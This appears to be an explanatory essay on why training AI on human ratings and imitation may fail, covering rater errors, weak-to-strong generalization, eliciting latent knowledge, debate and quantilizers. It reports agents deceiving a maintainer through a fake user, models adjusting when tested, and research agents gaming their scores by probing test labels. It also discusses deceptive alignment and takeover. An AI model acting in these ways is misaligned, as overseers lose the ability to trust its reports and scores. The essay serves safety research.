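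The evidence from coding supports the first point. The students wrote a few simple tests so consistently that Wen and colleagues could imitate this habit with a two-test rule, and a model trained on that rule then got past the students' real tests. Krestnikov's results with consistent false rules in mathematics also support this point.

But the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that some systematic mistakes are specific to particular raters, not common to people in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't favor agreeing with users who need correcting. Neither step would help with a mistake that everyone makes.

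In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave a darker warning about the method he helped develop. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a view he shared with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the method is a temporary fix because it rewards AI systems for scoring well, not for helping people. As systems get more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

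His main example was an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. Christiano fears this behaviour, in which an AI deceives people to reach a goal. But the example doesn't show that ratings caused the deception, because the agent was trying to complete a task rather than please a rater, and training on task outcomes could produce the same habit.

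In another of the lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Raters can score only the behaviour they see, so good ratings in a test are weaker evidence of how such a system will behave elsewhere. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

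### Subtracting the mistakes

Developers may be able to correct for raters' mistakes if the mistakes are regular and there is something better to compare the ratings with. Wen and colleagues knew which programs were correct, so they could measure how much the students overrated the wrong ones and adjust for it. Without such a check, developers can't tell from a high rating for a flattering reply whether the rater was mistaken about the facts or sincerely wanted comfort.

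Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* asks whether unlimited data would solve this. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and a computer with unlimited power. The task is to work out, even approximately, what the person wants. He considers this "easy" version far from solved.

The table includes the person's mistakes, so a perfectly accurate model of the person leads, Christiano writes, to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system needs a model of those mistakes, so that it can keep some parts of the behaviour and discard others. More accurate predictions won't supply one, because a model can predict behaviour perfectly without identifying which actions were mistakes.

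Lowering the temperature of the chess models in *Transcendence* relied on the very simple assumption that good moves are common and errors are scattered. This worked well overall, but not in positions where most players fell for the same trap.

Christiano accepts that simple models of mistakes work in narrow tasks such as driving. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions come from a messy collection of mental processes that evolution shaped for having descendants. He suspects that with better cognitive science, we might learn that the question of what people's hidden goal is wasn't well defined.

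### Three explanations for an umbrella

Two researchers, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), turned this worry into a theorem. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R describes how good each action is for that person in each situation. The planner p, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases, turns R into behaviour π:

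p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. The theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Knowing everything a person would ever do therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

Take a woman who always carries an umbrella when it rains.

| Explanation | Her goal | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
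| Rational | To stay dry | She does what serves her goal | Offer her a raincoat |
| Anti-rational | To get wet | She does what defeats her goal | Soak her |
| Indifferent | None | She would do the same whatever her goal | Nothing helps or harms her |

All three explanations fit everything she has done and make the same predictions about what she will do next, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. But they imply opposite ways of helping her. Mindermann and Armstrong's own rational version has even less content, since its goal is to do whatever the person does, with a reward of 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other.

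Mindermann and Armstrong make the surprising argument that we can't resolve this kind of ambiguity the way scientists usually do, by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any planner and goal that fit the behaviour can reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The odd explanations take only a few more lines than that description. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes, which makes it longer. We can also reverse both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation by adding just two minus signs.

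The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, which is why they call the simplicity results semi-formal. The basic theorem doesn't need this assumption.

They say that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about people's goals or reasoning, which observation alone can't justify. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, so they choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational woman, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake. If weaker chess players often make a bad move that loses a pawn, a program using this assumption would infer that they wanted to lose it.

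Other researchers assume that people have specific biases. For example, if people give too much weight to the next few minutes, a man who buys cigarettes every day and throws them away every night probably wants to quit. Another approach is to study how people err when we know their goal, as in chess, and assume that they err in similar ways elsewhere. For unclear cases, a commenter on Christiano's essay proposed protecting the person's ability to choose, even though this will sometimes satisfy their preferences less well.

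Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A language model trained on millions of people's discussions of each other's mistakes has probably picked up many of them. This is a decent answer to the theorem as a practical obstacle, since nobody has to learn a person's wishes from behaviour alone. But the shared assumptions are also human judgements, and they settle easy cases better than hard ones. Almost everyone would agree that the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry. They would agree much less about what Naveed and Fain's participants wanted. The participants may have wanted agreement, or wanted the truth from someone more tactful, or failed to notice which assistant was serving them well.

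### Who decides what someone wants

A student can be wrong about whether a program works, and running the program will show it. It is much harder to see how someone could be wrong about preferring a gentle reply to a blunt one. A person's wish has to be one they hold, so there is no outside standard to check it against. A system therefore can't discover that everyone is mistaken about their wishes in the way AlphaGo Zero discovered a corner variation that professionals had missed.

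A user's rating covers more than the user has special authority on. A diner with a peanut allergy who orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts has approved the curry but wants to stay well, and a waiter who warns them serves that wish better than one who just brings the food. Most questions to chatbots likewise involve both what the user wants and facts they may not know. A user who asks for comments on a job application is the authority on whether they want the job and how much criticism they can take at the moment, but has no special authority on whether the application is any good.

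People also change their minds. A user might give a flattering reply about their job application five stars in the evening and one star a month later, after a rejection. The later rating is better evidence about the application because it takes the consequences into account. But by then the user may also have decided that they never wanted that kind of work. This new wish doesn't make the old one a mistake, and a developer can't determine which of the two to serve by collecting more data about the user's behaviour.

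A chatbot can influence the wishes it is supposed to serve. Naveed and Fain describe an earlier experiment in which flattering AI made people in personal conflicts more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who says after such a conversation that they don't want to make up with a friend is sincere, but the chatbot helped create that wish. Asking people later what they want is therefore a weaker check if they have been talking to the system under test in the meantime. In the conversations Naveed and Fain studied themselves, the four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but those conversations lasted at most seven exchanges per topic.

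A good enough model might predict what a person would say after thinking for a month with all the relevant facts, and that prediction could well be a better guide for developers than a quick thumbs-up. To check the prediction, developers would still have to give some people the facts and a month to think, and then ask them.

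## Weak supervisors: labels from someone who knows less

A rater who has ten minutes to check a program will sometimes approve a faulty one, and this will happen more often as AI systems do work that their raters understand less well. Training methods for this situation are hard to test, because nobody can score the results without knowing the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by using a small AI model in place of the human rater. Its labels were often wrong, but the researchers also had the correct ones, so they could measure how much the mistakes mattered.

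### A small teacher and a large student

The team, at OpenAI, trained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They call this last score the ceiling, and they measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

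PGR = (student − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, or half, of the gap. This fraction would be 0 for a student that copied the small model exactly and 1 for a student that did as well as if all its labels had been correct.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows results for three kinds of task.

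| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Having the small model teach a medium one, which then taught a larger one |
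| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but results were worst for predicting preferences, the one thing a reward model is trained to do. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human ratings will probably work poorly for systems far more capable than the raters.

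The confidence method keeps the usual penalty for disagreeing with a label and adds a training term that strengthens the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the label. This helped a lot on most language tasks, but no method worked on everything.

### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

The chess models beat the players they copied because they removed independent errors. That can't be the main explanation here, since a small model's errors aren't random and tend to fall on certain kinds of examples.

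Suppose a small model labels film reviews and marks "not bad at all" as negative because of the word "bad". A larger model trained on these labels has already read enough text to tell praise from criticism, so the labels mostly show it which of its existing abilities to use. The quickest way for it to match most of them is to answer "positive" for praise. To match the rest, it would have to learn which phrases confuse the small model, which takes many more examples.

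The results fit this account. Larger students repeated the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

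Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way would copy its teacher perfectly and do no better than it. More labels help against random errors, but if the errors follow a pattern the student can learn, more labels eventually make it worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds, which imply that the teacher must be fairly good and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long.

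An experiment with science questions compared the effects of random errors and errors that a student can copy from its teacher. The researchers built a student that could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. They also took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's, and a student trained on them was much more accurate than the labels.

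### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

The researchers' main caveat is that the students in the experiment had no practice at predicting small models. Future language models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

To see how much this could matter, Burns and colleagues made the teacher's mistakes trivial to copy by adding a line to each question that gave the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

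This is an extreme test, since a person's opinion usually isn't written into the question. But the Maia models could sometimes predict a chess player's exact blunder, so a model can learn at least some human errors. The impressive results on language tasks probably overstate a bit how well models would learn from human supervisors.

The other caveat is that the students' pretraining text probably included questions like those in the tests, answered by people who knew the subject. A student that ignores a bad label may be relying on a better human answer from that text, so these results don't show that a model can surpass all of its human sources.

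Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an image classification experiment. AlexNet, an old classifier that gets 56.6% of ImageNet images right, labelled training images for a DINO model, which had already learned from unlabelled images. With only AlexNet's labels, the DINO model reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling.

### Training without outside labels

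If a model already has the ability, perhaps it doesn't need a teacher's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data by looking for answers that fit together. (Jiaxin Wen also led the experiment on misled raters.)

Take four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, which rules out some sets of labels. Among the rest, the method prefers labels that the model can predict from one another. Once it has seen "true" next to the claim about honesty, the model finds "true" more likely for the claim about correct code. The score for a whole set of labels is

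α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, and α sets how much predictability counts. If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, the sum is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If it gives each only 0.6, the sum is −2.04. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by giving everything the same label.

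There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck after a bad start.

| Task | Accuracy after training on outside labels | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
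|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one person's label per item) | 68.0% |

In the last row, the answer key is the majority vote of four people, so the result shows only that the model's labels predicted a group's opinion better than individual annotators' labels did.

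The blog posts are more interesting because people are bad at guessing the writer's gender from them. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance. Commercial chat models asked directly, and models prompted with the human labels, also did worse than the new method. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study hidden abilities, not to improve guesses about gender.

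This looks a lot like the hidden patterns that Cunningham described. The model had learned a regularity in human writing that human readers mostly miss, and it didn't fully use it when asked in the usual way. The posts come from a 2006 data set, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining, which Wen and colleagues couldn't check. The result is still good evidence that human labels can limit a model that was itself trained on human text.

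They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on those labels then scored the assistant's replies. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. But another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show which one people would find more useful.

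The method can't produce correct labels when they depend on something the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model's labels matched this preference no better than chance. The method can't recover a user's unusual wishes for the same reason, so someone still has to ask the user.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the successes by treating the pretrained model as a measure of simplicity. A set of labels takes less information to describe when the model assigns it a higher probability, and preferring such sets discourages overfitting. If this explanation is right, the method should fail when the simplest pattern in a set of examples has nothing to do with which ones are true.

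In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found this problem. They gave models political statements and asked which were factually correct, but most of the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Methods also did worse on maths problems when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. The team did not test Wen and colleagues' original method, but a related one that takes less compute, along with methods that train on easy questions with correct labels. None was reliable, and combining them helped only partly.

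### AI agents work on the problem

Burns and colleagues hoped weak labels might be enough to align a first AI that could do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. By 2026, AI agents were already doing some of that research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak labels.

Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small model and a larger one. The agents recovered 97% after five more days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

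One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, estimates how often the small model is wrong on different kinds of example. It then combines each label with the larger model's prediction, giving the label less weight where the small model seems unreliable. Christiano had argued that a system needs a model of people's mistakes to outperform them. The agents built a model of a small AI model's mistakes without ground-truth labels, although their method relies on the larger model being right often enough to reveal those mistakes.

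The 97% probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data, because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked and keep whichever version happened to score well. But the best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried the 78% method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect the reason is that they hadn't found a good way to get judgments from the larger model.

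The agents also hacked their reward. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted the test and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming data, some ran the programs to see which ones worked, although the task was to learn from the small model's labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught the agents because they had correct labels and could read the agents' code. They also needed those labels to score the agents, and nobody would have such labels for questions that people can't answer.

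### The diamond and the camera

Two years before the OpenAI experiment, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described how training on human labels could fail even if every label were correct. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, sensors and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would probably like best.

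Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. People would approve these plans because the video would look fine. But the predictor must represent the trick in its internal calculations to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

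People can train the reporter on simple cases for which they can supply correct answers, but two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" answers according to what the predictor's calculations represent, while the "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
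|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. It can't include cases like the last row, because the people labelling them would write "yes". If one did slip in with that label, the human simulator would match it and the direct translator would be marked wrong, so the labelling mistake would favour the wrong reporter.

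One proposed fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observers consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude everything is fine. The operator's label is "no", so a reporter that predicts the observers' belief now gets the answer wrong.

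But a bad reporter can still fit these labels by predicting what a very thorough person would believe after checking all 100 weaknesses. It is right in every case a human operator could create. It fails when the AI finds a plan that relies on something no person understands, such as an obscure fact about how transistors behave, because even the most thorough person would see nothing wrong.

Christiano and colleagues want methods that will work however capable AI becomes, so they reject a fix as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but it shows little about how often the bad reporter would appear in practice.

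They also considered changing the training so that it favours the direct translator, and the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where they worked, later ran a contest for more ideas. One idea described in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter can give different answers about two situations that look identical on camera. The counterexample is a reporter that makes up various events consistent with the video and picks one at random, using the predictor's calculations as a source of random numbers. Its answers also vary, but they give no information about the diamond.

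### What experiments have found since

Experiments suggest that models contain information they don't report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track whether a statement is true.

Getting the information out reliably is harder. When Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's opinion into every question, their student became nearly a human simulator, except that it simulated the small teacher model instead of a human. In Canavan and colleagues' test with the agreeing character, some methods also picked up what somebody believed instead of what was true.

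Training on easy cases, which is how the vault's reporter would learn, also has limits. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, all with correct labels. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good each evaluator is. The model could learn how answers change as evaluation improves, and developers could then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This might well improve on ordinary ratings, but the thorough human simulator would pass this training too, because every label in the data reflects only what some evaluator could find out.

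### Helping the judge

Developers can also try to improve the labels by giving the judge an AI assistant. A reviewer who can't read all of a 2,000-line program can still check an AI critic's claim that it crashes when a certain file is empty, by running it with that file empty. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and the judge picks a winner after reading both. Supporters of debate hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

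Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model solved programming or logic problems, the critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this judge with one that heard only from the stronger model defending its own answer. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

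In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic's claims help only a judge that checks them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

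In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

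Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The improvement is less impressive because the judges started below 50%. People who came away confused and guessed would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. In a larger pool that included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% were right, which is more convincing. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3%, but the group discussions didn't improve accuracy.

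AI judges gave mixed results. When they were assigned no prior beliefs about the subject, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model could therefore make the training signal worse by adding debate.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate would solve the vault problem even if it worked perfectly. Training an AI that can explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more resources than training the predictor itself. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds the way it does could take far more resources to build than one that only predicts how it folds, and without the explanation a judge has nothing to check.

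## Stopping at human level on purpose

Some safety researchers prefer an AI that stays near human level, because a system that acts as people do is unlikely to do something catastrophic that no person would do. On this view, the human-level limit that Silver and Sutton criticize is worth having, at least in systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

### A good copy of a person

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, gives the purest version of the argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that much power would let everyone die. An AI that took control and then allowed human extinction would be a terrible imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from a real one. A system that has learned to imitate people well will therefore probably not do this.

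Reinforcement learning doesn't offer the same reassurance. If an agent's reward is a company's profit, the highest reward might go to a plan that no employee would consider, such as blackmailing the tax office. In imitation learning the same plan scores badly, because the employees' records contain nothing like it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to the helper systems that developers use to train or check a main system, such as reward models. It rates the main system's ability to exploit a helper as "medium" for both reinforcement learning on a reward model and imitation learning, but rates the incentive to do so as "high" for reinforcement learning and "low" for imitation learning. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The incentives differ because fooling a reward model raises the reward, while an imitator only gets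 a better score by matching what people did.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also holds only if people would be safe in the AI's position. Nobody has taken over the world partly because nobody has been able to. A copy of a person that thinks a thousand times faster and works alongside a million other copies would have opportunities no person has had. It might still refuse to let humanity die out, as most people would, but the history of what people do with unusual power is less reassuring.

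### Could a planner hide inside the imitator?

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would still be dangerous. In most of these arguments, some part of the system develops its own goal and takes over the system's behaviour.

Yudkowsky supplied two of the six. The first is that predicting a person well requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the system that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could do so better with all the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect only that calculation, so it has no reason to consider plans for the outside world.

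Yudkowsky's second argument is that a system able to simulate people making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. A system can work out which emails a manager would send to order computers without sending any emails. They add that predicting people takes only the human kind of planning, which is decent but a bit lazy.

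Evan Hubinger and colleagues described an AI that behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once people start using it. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, but many people apply the argument to imitation too. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator of this kind would need one part to work out what a person would do and another to approve the answer every time. During training the second part only ever approves, which is trivial, so training should gradually remove it or give it a more useful job. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

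David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried that a system trained to imitate people might instead learn to do a task as well as possible, because that is a simpler rule than doing it as a person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rules this out, since nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Krueger had heard a similar reply in a 2019 forum debate, *Just Imitate Humans?*, and called it a very good argument, but wasn't sure it was decisive. A neural network might learn that people plan before it learns the shortcuts and limits in how they plan, and in between it might plan dangerously well.

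The remaining two arguments are stranger. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that concludes it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter note that a human author can write that a superintelligent character takes over the world, but can't write a plan that would work. Christiano suggested that a predictor might come to believe that its data was produced by intelligent beings elsewhere, who could then insert a harmful "prediction" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter think an explanation without the beings is much simpler and fits the data equally well.

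Many of these replies depend on which explanation is simplest, and nobody has measured that for a large neural network. The reply to Yudkowsky's first argument seems weakest for language models, because their training data includes many descriptions of how companies train and use them. A part of such a model could learn from that text that its output affects the world. But the six arguments only describe what could happen, and Cohen and Hutter are right to ask for evidence at each step.

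They want regulators to restrict AI agents that plan over long periods, and to treat imitation learners more leniently. Few leading systems would now qualify for leniency, because developers also train them on ratings and checked answers. Even a pure imitator can outperform its sources after an adjustment, as the chess models did at a low temperature.

### A house, a computer and some happy people

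*Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether imitations of people could be capable enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. It proposes putting a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them pictures, videos and recordings, and logging what they type in response. An AI system would learn to predict their typing. Its makers would then stop its learning and run many copies of it, each thinking much faster than a person. The copies could help with global coordination and with policing dangerous AI projects.

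One commenter doubted that such copies would arrive in time. An imitation accurate enough to be safe has to reproduce a person in great detail, including irrelevant quirks, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can leave out. But a system trained to reach a goal can ignore whatever doesn't help. The commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning had matched people at multiplayer video games before imitation did.

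The author replied that taking over the world is harder than winning a game, because an AI would have to predict how people would respond and work out how to fool them, which requires a good model of human reasoning. The commenter answered that an AI could still take over with a very rough idea of human values, since it would only need to know that people would oppose it. A safe imitation of a person, however, would have to get those values right. The author thought small errors in values would be tolerable, since complete indifference to human life would be an extreme mistake for a model of a person.

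So far, the commenter seems to have been right about timing. Developers added reinforcement learning to language models within a few years of the debate, well before anyone had a copy of a person they would trust to police the world.

### Copying someone who keeps learning

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's reward proposals, argued that imitation can capture what a person knows at a given moment but not their ability to work out new things over weeks and months. People's brains change as they learn, but a trained imitator normally has fixed parameters, so it would have to reproduce the effects of that learning without any lasting change to itself.

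In one of Byrnes's examples, developers train AlphaZero by self-play up to a chess rating of 2500 and then stop. They record every stage of its improvement and train a language model to imitate the whole process. Byrnes is confident that the model, with its parameters fixed, couldn't continue the process up to 3500. The only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm, not just imitating one.

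This creates a dilemma for imitation as a safety plan. Byrnes thinks an imitator that doesn't keep learning is too limited to do the work its makers need. But if they add a separate learning process, it is no longer a pure imitator, and the new process may change how it behaves. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man player that first learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind to them once it practises to raise its score.

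Defenders of imitation reply that a model can learn by writing notes to itself, without changing its parameters. After fixing a difficult bug, a programming agent might record where to look next time. Today's models can reread very long texts while they work, so the notes could build up over a whole project.

Byrnes doubts that notes can replace understanding. Imagine a language model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Its users give it several textbooks on the subject and ask a question the books don't answer. A human student would struggle at first but understand the books after some weeks. The model has to make sense of them again for each word it writes, in a fixed number of processing steps. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, and that its own notes wouldn't help because they would be as hard to understand as the textbooks.

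The best reply is that writing also gives the model more steps. It can work out one idea, put it into words it can easily use, and build on those words later. One defender thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such explanations well. That might preserve the model's ability to learn, but the safety argument would still fail because the model would no longer be learning only from imitation.

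Another reply is that the problem lies in the standard design of language models, not in imitation. A different design might carry forward a richer memory and learn as it goes, while still being trained only to match what people do. If this worked, it would escape the dilemma because the system would be imitating human learning too, but Byrnes expects it to fail in practice.

Some experiments have trained models on records of another program's learning, and a few of these models improved faster than the program did. But a model that has seen the program's later successes may just have learned the winning strategy. A fairer test would cut the records off while the program was still improving and see whether the model kept getting better.

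The October mathematics results show that a model can solve some open problems after a few hours of written reasoning, so learning slowly, as people do, isn't the only way to get new results. These results don't refute Byrnes, because nobody has shown that the model learned by imitation alone. Solving a problem mathematicians have already stated is also different from inventing a subject like linear algebra.

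### Choosing from the top 1%

A system could choose among the things people might do instead of copying them exactly. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q, where each action counts in proportion to how likely a person is to take it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this method in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

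The random choice limits how much more harm the system can do than a person would. Let h(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions outside the top fraction have a probability of 0. Those inside it had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. For every action, therefore,

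Q(a) ≤ h(a) / q

If c(a) is the harm an action does, and no action does less than zero harm, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ h(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is a person's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level, or 100 times when q = 0.01.

Suppose that once in a million tries, a human trader asked to make money would choose a plan that crashes the stock market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose that plan at most once in 10,000 tries, while a profit maximizer would choose it every time if it was expected to make the most money. If the trader chose such plans once in 200 tries, however, the quantilizer could choose them up to half the time.

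The cap applies to good ideas too. A brilliant investment that a person would think of once in a million tries gets a probability of at most one in 10,000. Within that cap, a quantilizer does as well as possible, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before giving any to others. Developers can get the same cap more simply by drawing 100 human-like actions and using the best one. An action must be among the 100 to be used, so it is at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

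The drift penalty in chatbot training is much weaker. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^10, or about 22,000.

The bound is only as good as the model of human behaviour it relies on. If an imitator gives the market crash a probability of one in 10,000 when the true probability for humans is one in a million, the quantilizer may choose it 1% of the time. Estimating such rare events accurately takes either a huge amount of data or a very good understanding of people, and mistakes about them would hardly affect the imitator's ordinary score.

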